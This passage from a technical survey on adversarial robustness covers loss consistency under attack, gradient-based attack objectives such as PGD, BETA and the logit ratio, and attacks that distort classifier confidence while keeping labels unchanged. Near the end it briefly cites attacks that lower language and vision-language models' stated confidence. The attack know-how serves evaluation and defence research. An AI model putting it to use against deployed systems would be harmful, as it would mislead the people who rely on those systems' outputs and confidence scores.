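The cross-entropy approaches its lowest possible value, $\log 2$, while the robust error stays at 100%. A classifier that always predicted "horse" would have a robust error of only 50%. Where labels conflict evenly, a convex loss is lowest for an output on the decision boundary. The output of a classifier close to that optimum can fall on different sides of the boundary at nearby points, so the attacker can choose a point where the predicted label is wrong.

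Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) gave an early version of this result in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. ("Calibrated" here means consistent when each input is considered separately, not that confidence matches accuracy.) They proved that no convex loss is calibrated in this sense under attack when the classifier must be linear. In one of their illustrations, the best linear classifier under a convex hinge loss left 10.4% of inputs close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex loss that levels off for large errors.

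The paper by Bao and colleagues had also stated that the pointwise property guarantees consistency. Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample in 2021, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrigendum, which also corrected their definition but kept the result about convex losses. The guarantee fails because, under attack, the output at one point can affect the loss on every input within the attacker's reach of that point. Without an attacker, an unrestricted classifier's output can be optimized at each point separately, so results that hold at each point also hold overall.

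Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, removed the restriction to linear classifiers and showed that no convex loss of the margin can be consistent under attack. They also objected to the rule, used by Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues, that ties count as errors. If a single input has either label with equal probability, cross-entropy is lowest at a tie. Counting that tie as an error for both labels gives an error rate of 100%, whereas always choosing one label gives 50%. Convex losses are therefore inconsistent under this rule even without an attacker. Meunier and colleagues instead assign ties to a fixed class, as do the two-class results below. The earlier example contains no ties, so the choice of rule doesn't affect it.

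### Losses that pass the test

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) settled which losses are consistent under attack in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. For a continuous loss that never rises with the margin and falls towards zero, the condition is

$$\inf_m \; \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(-m) \; < \; \phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss at a point where the two labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss at a tie. Committing to one label must therefore give a strictly lower average loss than staying on the boundary.

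| Loss | Loss at a tie | Lowest average on an even split | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Brier score | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Linear loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| $\rho$-margin loss | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Sigmoid loss shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |

With two classes, the Brier score and the linear loss are convex in $p_y$, though not in the margin, and convexity in $p_y$ is enough to make them fail the test. The average of such a loss at $p$ and $1-p$ is never below its value at one half. So every strictly convex loss on the true-class probability fails, and so does the whole $\alpha$-logarithmic family.

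The $\rho$-margin loss is 1 for every wrong label, falls linearly as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen value $\rho$, and is 0 from there on. The shifted sigmoid loss, $1/(1 + e^{m-\tau})$ with $\tau > 0$, is a smooth curve of similar shape. Meunier and colleagues proposed a class of losses that includes the shifted sigmoid loss and showed that these losses have the pointwise property. They also conjectured that the losses were fully consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed this.

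The $\rho$-margin loss is never lower than label error, and its lowest possible robust value equals the lowest possible robust error. If a classifier's robust $\rho$-margin loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible value, its robust error is therefore within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible error.

These losses also share some of label error's drawbacks. The $\rho$-margin loss is constant wherever the label is wrong, so its gradient there is zero and can't help correct the mistake. It is also constant once the margin exceeds $\rho$. It is of little use to someone who needs probabilities. Cross-entropy is useful for estimating probabilities because it is convex, but its convexity also makes it inconsistent for robust labels.

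### When cross-entropy is still safe

Consistency must hold for every data distribution, so a single counterexample makes a loss inconsistent. In the standard counterexample, both classes have the same distribution. Cross-entropy works on many other distributions.

The easiest case is data on which some classifier has no robust errors, for instance when inputs of different classes are always more than twice the attack budget apart. Meunier and colleagues showed that in this case, any loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* adds a rate by showing that the robust error is at most the robust loss divided by $\phi(0)$. For cross-entropy, $\phi(0)$ is $\log 2$, which gives the bound Wu and colleagues had proved. The CIFAR-10 training images that Bhagoji and colleagues studied are an example of this case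 at the standard budget.

Minimizing robust cross-entropy also minimizes robust error when the conflict is uneven. Suppose the horse has weight 0.7 and the deer 0.3. If a classifier gets the horse wrong, the attacker can push the horse's probability to one half or less, so the robust cross-entropy is at least 0.693. Any classifier with a lower robust cross-entropy makes only the unavoidable error on the deer. The lowest possible value is 0.611, so training can fall somewhat short of the minimum and still produce such a classifier.

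That room shrinks quickly as the weights become more equal. At 0.51 and 0.49, the lowest possible cross-entropy is only 0.0002 below $\log 2$. Cross-entropy is technically consistent there, but a classifier could come within 0.0003 of the optimum and still have a robust error of 100%, and no practical training procedure is likely to get closer than that.

Massart's noise condition expresses this idea in general. It requires the probability of each label to stay at least some fixed distance from one half. Bao and colleagues showed that convex losses can regain the pointwise property under such a condition. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, by Natalie Frank, applies the condition to the data after an optimal attack, which is where conflicts arise. If each label's probability then stays at least $a$ away from one half, the excess robust error is at most

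$$\frac{2.62}{\phi(0) - C\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)}$$

times the excess robust loss, where $C(\eta)$ is the lowest expected loss when one label has probability $\eta$. For the horse and the deer, $a$ is 0.2 and the factor is about 32. An excess cross-entropy of 0.01 therefore limits the excess robust error to 0.32, whereas the direct argument above limits it to zero. Frank notes that the constant may not be the best possible. A harder problem is that nobody knows in general which clean data sets will satisfy the condition after an attack, and clean data that satisfy it can violate it once the attacker has moved them.

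A weaker condition is enough for consistency without a fixed rate. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, cross-entropy is consistent under attack if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every way of labelling the points where they differ is also optimal. Equivalently, under some optimal attack, the set of points where both labels are equally likely has zero probability.

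For two Gaussian classes on a line, with equal weight and equal spread, whether cross-entropy is consistent depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget is less than half the distance between their centres, the optimal attack shifts the classes towards each other without making them coincide. The best classifier is then essentially unique, and cross-entropy is consistent. Once the budget reaches half the distance, the attacker can make the two classes identical. Always choosing the first class and always choosing the second are then both optimal, with a robust error of 50%, but many ways of dividing the line between the classes are worse. Nearly optimal cross-entropy no longer guarantees nearly optimal robust error. If the two Gaussians have the same centre and different spreads, the best classifier is essentially unique at every budget.

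Frank regards the failures as atypical, and these examples support that view for simple distributions. But Frank also cites a distribution that has a unique best ordinary classifier but more than one best robust classifier, however small the allowed perturbation. The methods for finding all the optimal classifiers work mainly in one dimension, so nobody can yet check the condition for images.

Even where consistency fails, some classifier with the lowest robust cross-entropy also has the lowest robust error. Frank shows that, with two classes, a single function describes the label probabilities under an optimal attack. Applying the right transformation to this function for each loss gives an optimal classifier for that loss, and labelling each point by whether the function is above one half gives the lowest robust error. Consistency fails when classifiers without this structure come close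 to the lowest robust cross-entropy without coming close to the lowest robust error.

With three classes, a classifier can have nearly the lowest possible robust cross-entropy and much higher robust error than necessary, even when the class weights are unequal. In the triangle example, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the lowest robust cross-entropy is 0.693, which requires a tie at every meeting point. Suppose instead that the two classes at each meeting point get probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, with the first class ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third, and the third ahead of the first. The attacker can then move every input to the meeting point where its class loses. The robust cross-entropy rises only to 0.695, but the robust error is 100%, compared with 60% for the best labels.

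All these results assume an unrestricted classifier, but a real network can represent only some functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) argues that consistency over all functions isn't relevant to learning within a narrower family, and develops bounds for specific families instead. It cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses consistent only within the chosen family performed significantly better than one consistent over all functions. A restricted family could exclude the classifiers that exploit near-ties, but continuity alone doesn't exclude them, because a smooth network can output 0.51 at one point and 0.49 at another.

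## Searching for the worst perturbation

The limits in the previous section assume an attacker who always finds the worst allowed change. Nobody can do that reliably against a large network, so a published robustness score also depends on the search method and the quantity the attacker tried to maximize.

### Climbing a loss in small steps

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues popularized. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be a better word.) With a max-norm budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, it works like this:

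1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each of the image's 3,072 numbers.
3. Raise every number with a positive slope by 2/255 and lower every number with a negative slope by 2/255.
4. If a number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
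5. Go back to step 2, usually for 10 to 100 rounds.

If the loss were linear in the input, the best attack in the max norm would move every number by the full budget in the direction of its slope. This is why step 3 uses only the sign of each slope. The fast gradient sign method, which Zhao describes as a one-step attack, takes a single step of this kind with the full budget.

The zero-one loss is flat away from the decision boundary, so its gradient there is zero and step 3 of PGD would leave the perturbation unchanged. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy instead.

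Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck on poor local peaks by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, though they couldn't rule out isolated peaks. This is good evidence about how large the loss can get, but weaker evidence about whether the label can change, because a perturbation with a lower loss may be the one that changes it.

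A fixed step size is another weakness. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, which starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far. It did better than the best of six ordinary versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks when cross-entropy was the objective.

### The highest loss can have the right label

Taking better steps doesn't help if the loss is highest at a perturbation that the model still classifies correctly. Robey and colleagues give an example that works for any large number of classes. With ten classes, suppose the budget allows two perturbations. One makes the output nearly uniform, with 0.12 for the true class, 0.08 for one rival and 0.10 for each of the other eight. The other gives the true class 0.48 and a single rival 0.52.

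| | Nearly uniform output | Two-way output |
|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Strongest rival | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| All rivals together | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Label | right | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.12 | 0.73 |
| Margin in logits | 0.18 | −0.08 |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the nearly uniform output and reports no adversarial example because the label is still correct. More computing time wouldn't help, since the attacker has already found the maximum loss. Adding classes makes the mismatch worse, because the loss of a nearly uniform output grows with $\log K$ while that of a narrow two-way error stays near $\log 2$.

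The cause is easiest to see when cross-entropy is written in terms of logits:

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

Cross-entropy depends on the rival classes only through a sum, so many weak rivals can outweigh one strong one. However, whether the predicted label is correct depends only on the strongest rival. *MMA Training* (2018) shows that cross-entropy gives a PGD attacker the same direction as a "soft" margin, which replaces the strongest rival with a smooth total over all of them.

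Robey and colleagues also work through an example with a linear classifier and a two-dimensional input, $(x_1, x_2)$. The true class has logit $-x_2$, and the other two classes have logits $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The original input is (0, −1), and the attacker may move it by up to 0.8 in the Euclidean norm.

| Perturbation | Logits, true class first | True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
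| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.551 | right |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.970 | right |
| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.399 | 0.920 | wrong |

The second row is the global maximum of cross-entropy. At the original input, increasing $x_1$ raises one rival class's score exactly as much as it lowers the other's, so cross-entropy has zero slope in $x_1$. A gradient attack that starts there moves only $x_2$ and never changes the predicted label.

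### One search for each rival

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to search for what the attacker actually wants, a rival class that overtakes the true one. For each rival $j$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the rival's lead, $z_j - z_y$, and then keeps the perturbation with the largest lead over all rivals:

$$\max_{j \ne y} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

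They call this the best targeted attack, or BETA. In the ten-class example, it picks the two-way output, where the rival leads by 0.08.

The predicted label is wrong when some rival class has a higher logit than the true class, so the maximum in the formula is positive exactly when some allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. If ties count as errors, a maximum of zero is also a successful attack. The order of the two maximizations doesn't matter, so the attacker can run $K-1$ separate searches, one for each rival, each with a smooth objective.

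The equivalence holds for the true maximum, which gradient steps may still miss. Maximizing the rival's lead can therefore return the wrong perturbation only if the search is imperfect, whereas maximizing cross-entropy can do so even if the search is perfect.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) found that attacking each wrong class separately tends to measure robustness more accurately than a single search, although its theory covered only linear functions. A single search on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, is also exact in principle, but it can keep pushing toward whichever wrong class scores highest at the start.

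Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench ranking, on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255. BETA used 30 steps from a single start, while AutoAttack ran four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. The most robust network classified 70.78% of images correctly under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. BETA was also about five times faster on average.

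This shows that a well-chosen objective can replace a lot of computation, but the gain isn't unique to BETA. AutoAttack already contains an attack that targets one rival class at a time, and with the same 30 steps and single start, that attack alone did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks.

### Training against the margin

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker raises cross-entropy and the trainer lowers it, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Robey and colleagues give the two sides different objectives, hence the "non-zero-sum game" in their title. The attacker uses BETA, and the trainer lowers the cross-entropy on the images BETA finds.

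Their claim that training on perturbations chosen to maximize cross-entropy doesn't guarantee any improvement in robustness is too strong, because Wu and colleagues proved a bound that guarantees a low robust error when the true robust cross-entropy is low enough. But the bound gives no guarantee once that loss reaches 0.693.

Robey and colleagues' own objective gives a tighter bound on the robust error. If BETA finds a wrong label whenever one exists, the average cross-entropy on its images is at least $\log 2$ times the robust error and at most the robust cross-entropy. In the ten-class example, it is 0.73, while the robust cross-entropy is 2.12. However, training no longer corrects the output that was flat but correctly labelled. This is a drawback for someone who needs the probabilities, because that output harms them more than the mislabelled one.

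Robey and colleagues claim that their method eliminates robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in training. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one in several ways. Since the true robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest figure from any attack, these are the lowest figures they report for each network:

| Training method | Attack steps in training | Best version | Final version |
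|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 10 | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 10 | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA training | 10 | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA training | 20 | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The drop between the best and final versions almost disappears with BETA training. The best versions from BETA and ordinary training differ much less than the final ones, so stopping ordinary training early would give most of the same benefit. BETA training also takes considerably more computation, because it runs a separate search for each rival class on every training image.

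The evidence that the choice of surrogate causes robust overfitting is weaker. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, repeated the claim without adding to the evidence, and no independent test of the training method appears to have been published. Related experiments give reasons for caution:

- *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that using a margin loss to generate training attacks caused noticeable gradient masking, meaning that the network's gradients became less useful to an attacker without the network becoming equally robust. Those attacks didn't target each rival separately, so this isn't a direct test of BETA training. It does mean that a network trained this way needs testing with attacks that don't depend on gradients, and Robey and colleagues' comparison of training methods includes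 none.
- *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found that margin-based attacks helped more when each training attack had a single step than when it had several. BETA training uses several.

Other remedies also work. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting to a trainer that becomes too strong for the attacker after the cut in step size, which lets the network memorize features of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. In a comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), the best version of a network trained with that paper's method, ReBAT, had an accuracy of 50.72% under AutoAttack, and the final version had 50.70%. The network was closely related to the ones that Robey and colleagues trained. Large amounts of generated training data also remove most of the problem, as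 described earlier. A mismatched surrogate may contribute to robust overfitting, but it probably isn't the whole cause, because such different changes have the same effect.

### When confidence spoils the gradient

Cross-entropy can also fail as an objective because of the size of the logits. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

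If the classifier is almost certain of the right class, $p_y - 1$ and every other $p_i$ are close to zero. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't stop PGD, which uses only the signs of the slopes. But a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and then the image doesn't move.

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) shows that the gradient vanishes once the top logit leads the second by about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. One published CIFAR-10 defence had leads in the thousands, too large for any of these precisions. Its measured accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.12% under a cross-entropy attack, but only 40.06% when Yu and Xu rescaled the logits at each step of the attack.

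Very low confidence causes trouble too. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, studied 19 networks and found two whose logits were all close to zero, so that no prediction had a confidence above 0.51. For one of them, the measured robust accuracy depended almost entirely on the attack's objective:

| Objective | Accuracy under attack |
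|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Distance to the one-hot target, on rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| The same distance, with random noise added to the output | 7.54% |

The distance in the third row is the square root of the Brier score. Replacing cross-entropy with this distance made almost no difference, whereas rescaling lowered accuracy by 34 points. The noise pushes the attack towards a wider range of wrong classes. With more steps and restarts, the last attack reduced accuracy to 1.03%.

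Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss of such a network changes too little from one step to the next. The gradient formula points to another reason, unrelated to rounding. When all the probabilities are nearly equal, the rival classes have nearly equal weights $p_i$, so the attack moves towards the average of the rivals instead of the closest one. Enlarging the logits puts more weight on the leading rivals.

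The same reasoning casts some doubt on Yu and Xu's account of less extreme networks. They noticed that a cross-entropy attack often shrinks the true class's lead almost to zero and then stalls, and they attribute this to rounding errors, which grow near the boundary. But in their tests, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic barely changed the measured robustness of a network trained with TRADES. If rounding were the main problem there, the extra precision should have strengthened the attack. Their method enlarges the logits as the lead shrinks, which makes cross-entropy behave more like a margin loss, and this could explain much of the improvement.

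### An objective that ignores scale

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio avoids exponentials altogether:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. For logits of 3.11, 0.41 and 0 with the first class true, it is $-2.70/3.11 \approx -0.87$. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged but raises the first logit's lead over the second to 270, large enough for the cross-entropy gradient to vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

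Across the 43 networks, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the plain margin and 48.53% with the logit ratio. A few large failures explain much of cross-entropy's poor average. The plain margin was the strongest of these three objectives on 12 of Schwinn and colleagues' 19 networks, cross-entropy on four and the logit ratio on three. The logit ratio is valuable mainly because it fails less badly on unusual networks. It uses only a few of the logits, and Yu and Xu suggest this is why cross-entropy sometimes beats it.

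Many of these networks date from 2018 to 2020, and the most extreme failures involve defences that stronger attacks have since broken. AutoAttack, the standard test, still guards against such failures by using more than one loss. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as including one version of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and another with the logit ratio.

### How much the choice of attack matters

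Le and colleagues recently measured smaller but still substantial differences on more ordinary networks. They attacked one ResNet-18 for each of three data sets, using a max-norm budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The minimum-margin attack in the table searches directly for a small or negative margin.

| Data set | Clean | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | Minimum margin | AutoAttack |
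|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 58.39% | 57.58% | 56.01% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 33.55% | 28.85% | 27.90% | 27.68% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 29.34% | 27.34% | 25.66% | 25.26% |

Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the cross-entropy attack missed 285 on which AutoAttack found a wrong label. AutoAttack's additional searches account for some of that gap, but the objective probably accounts for a large part, because the minimum-margin attack closed most of it in 2 minutes, compared with 104 for AutoAttack.

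### Which way the errors run

A search can miss the worst perturbation, so each accuracy under attack in the table is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a loss measured the same way would be a lower bound on robust loss. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is on both scores.

Using one score's perturbations to measure the other adds a further error in the same direction. If the two outputs in the ten-class example are the only ones the attacker can cause, these are the results:

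| Attack objective | Label error found | Cross-entropy found |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 2.12 |
| Largest rival lead | 1 | 0.73 |
| True worst case | 1 | 2.12 |

Each attacker gets one score right and understates the damage on the other. An evaluator who wants both scores should run both searches, keep all the perturbed images, and take the worst value of each score separately. Images saved from AutoAttack aren't enough for measuring robust loss, because it drops each image at the first wrong label. (Attacks can also be designed to do as much damage as possible without changing the label.)

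When two networks are compared, both accuracy figures may be too high, but by different amounts, so the difference between them can be wrong in either direction. In Schwinn and colleagues' main comparison, the low-confidence network had an accuracy of 52.33% under a cross-entropy attack, while another network had 45.83%. Their own attack reduced the low-confidence network's accuracy to 7.54%, but the other network's only to 44.49%.

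## Attacks that change confidence and leave the label alone

An ordinary ResNet-50 network recognises a Samoyed dog in an ImageNet photograph. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows two perturbed versions of the photograph, both with a perturbation budget of 0.03. The first makes the network label the dog "Eskimo" with 76% confidence. The second leaves the label as "Samoyed" but lowers its confidence to 2.3%, still the highest of the 1,000 classes. An evaluator who scores only labels counts the first version as an error and the second as correct.

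### Down on right answers, up on wrong ones

An attacker who must leave every predicted label unchanged can still lower the model's confidence in correct predictions or raise its confidence in wrong ones. Suppose a two-class system accepts any prediction with confidence above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. It receives ten images and labels nine correctly.

| | Confidence on the nine right | Confidence on the one wrong | Accepted |
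|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.92 | 0.65 | nine, all right |
| Confidence lowered on right answers | 0.62 | 0.65 | none |
| Confidence raised on the wrong answer | 0.92 | 0.99 | ten, one wrong |

The first attack sends every image to a person, and the second lets the error through unchecked. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classes the first as a threat to a system's availability and the second as a threat to its integrity. Either attack also spoils a ranking of cases by confidence, because it puts the wrong prediction first of the ten. Neither changes accuracy, which is 90% in every row.

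### The attack on selective prediction

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in its wrong ones, without changing the predicted labels. One of the paper's examples is a company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker could make the model most confident of repayment by people who will default, and a monitor that tracked only accuracy would not detect the attack.

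Their attack takes one gradient step that lowers the confidence of the predicted class if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, the attacker halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, the attacker leaves the image unchanged. The attacker needs the true labels, or another model accurate enough to guess them. Such an attack can work with small perturbations, because it doesn't have to cross a decision boundary and does some harm as soon as one wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one.

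Galil and El-Yaniv measured the harm to selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. Averaging the selective risk over all coverages gives one number for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet network, when the attacker had full access to it:

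| Max-norm budget | Accuracy | Mean selective risk | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.67% | 6.9% | 0.958 | 0.322 |
| 0.00005 | 77.67% | 8.1% | 1.000 | 0.343 |
| 0.0005 | 77.67% | 29.2% | 1.416 | 0.516 |
| 0.005 | 77.67% | 55.3% | 2.837 | 0.815 |

At the largest budget, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. This is close to the worst an attack can do without changing the predicted labels, which is to make every error more confident than every correct prediction. In that case, if $e$ is the error rate, the selective risk is 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and $e/c$ at any larger coverage $c$, so its mean over all coverages is $e(1 - \log e)$. For an error rate of 22.33%, the mean is 55.8%.

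The largest budget is only about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the CIFAR-10 standard. Perturbations within the two smaller budgets are less than half of one step in an 8-bit image, so rounding to whole colour values would erase them. They show how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file couldn't use them.

SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain, did no better. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 77.8% of the images and mislabelled 0.67% of those. With a budget of 0.005, Galil and El-Yaniv raised this error rate to 8.29% at the same coverage. The rate could not have exceeded 8.30%, because the network mislabelled only 6.46% of all the images.

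### Expected calibration error

Much of the later work measures the damage by expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Without an attack, nine of the predictions for the ten images above have confidence 0.92 and are correct, so the gap in their bin is 0.08. The tenth has confidence 0.65 and is wrong, so the gap in its bin is 0.65. With ten bins, the ECE is $0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.137$.

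Lowering the confidence of the right answers raises the ECE to 0.277. But raising the confidence of the wrong answer to 0.99, the attack that let an error past the reviewer, reduces the ECE to 0.027 and makes the classifier look better calibrated. The ECE falls because all ten predictions are now in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.927 and the accuracy is 0.90, so the confident error offsets the slight underconfidence of the other nine.

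A classifier can also have a perfect ECE while making the same prediction for every image. If 70% of the images show horses and 30% show deer, a classifier that always gives "horse" 0.70 is right 70% of the time with confidence 0.70, so its ECE is 0. A second classifier that gives the true class 0.90 on every image is always right, but its ECE is 0.10. Cross-entropy ranks the second classifier as better, with a loss of 0.105 compared with 0.611 for the first.

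So ECE can't replace a proper score, which rewards a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. With plenty of data, the true probabilities have an ECE near zero, but so does the constant prediction. With little data, ECE can even be lower for a false report than for the true probability. If a bin holds a single image that has a 70% chance of being a horse, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.42 for a forecaster who reports 0.70 and 0.30 for one who reports 1.

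### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that keep the predicted label:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the top class's lead over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack pushes the top class's probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the first on right predictions and the second on wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv did.
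- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each image and moves the prediction towards it.

The attacks in this table targeted a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention instead of convolutions. They only queried the networks and used no gradients. The data sets were CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last five columns give the ECE.

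| Network and data | Accuracy | Before | Under | Over | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
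| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six rows. The classifiers in those rows were right more often than their confidence implied, so raising their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. The attack also raised confidence in the wrong predictions, but these were too few to affect the average much.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet predictions on CIFAR-100 with confidence near 0.90, lowering it by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by ten points took 36.5. Softmax explains at least part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires changing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires a change of 2.4.

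Detectors designed for ordinary attacks often missed attacks that changed only confidence. On CIFAR-100, one detector distinguished clean images from those altered by the original query-based attack with 98.0% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 65.5% for the underconfidence version. On traffic signs, however, some detectors still caught over 90% of the gradient-based versions.

### Attacks on other measures of uncertainty

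A classifier's top probability is only one measure of its uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off, and a deep ensemble trains several networks separately. Both treat disagreement between the predictions as uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues attacked these two methods and a third, based on distance to a typical example of each class, on CIFAR-10. Their most effective attack on the first two pulls all the predictions towards the class that is already ahead, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true label.

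With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the variance between ensemble members fell to about one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. A second test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never learned, and perturbed the CIFAR-100 images. Under the strongest attacks, the systems rejected CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 images. Attacks that raise uncertainty were left to later work.

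Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust of these methods, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv had found them more resilient than a single network. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, while Ledda and colleagues measured how much an attacker could reduce the uncertainty itself.

Researchers have since extended such attacks to other systems. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) covers networks that classify data arranged as graphs. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks reduce the confidence language models state in words even when the answer stays the same, though by less than when it changes. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) perturbed images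 by up to 8/255 without changing a word of the model's answer. Wrong answers then ranked above right ones by confidence in almost every setting they tested, and a system that deferred when confidence was low could do worse than one that accepted every answer.

### Does training for robust accuracy protect confidence?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarial training protects confidence as well as labels.

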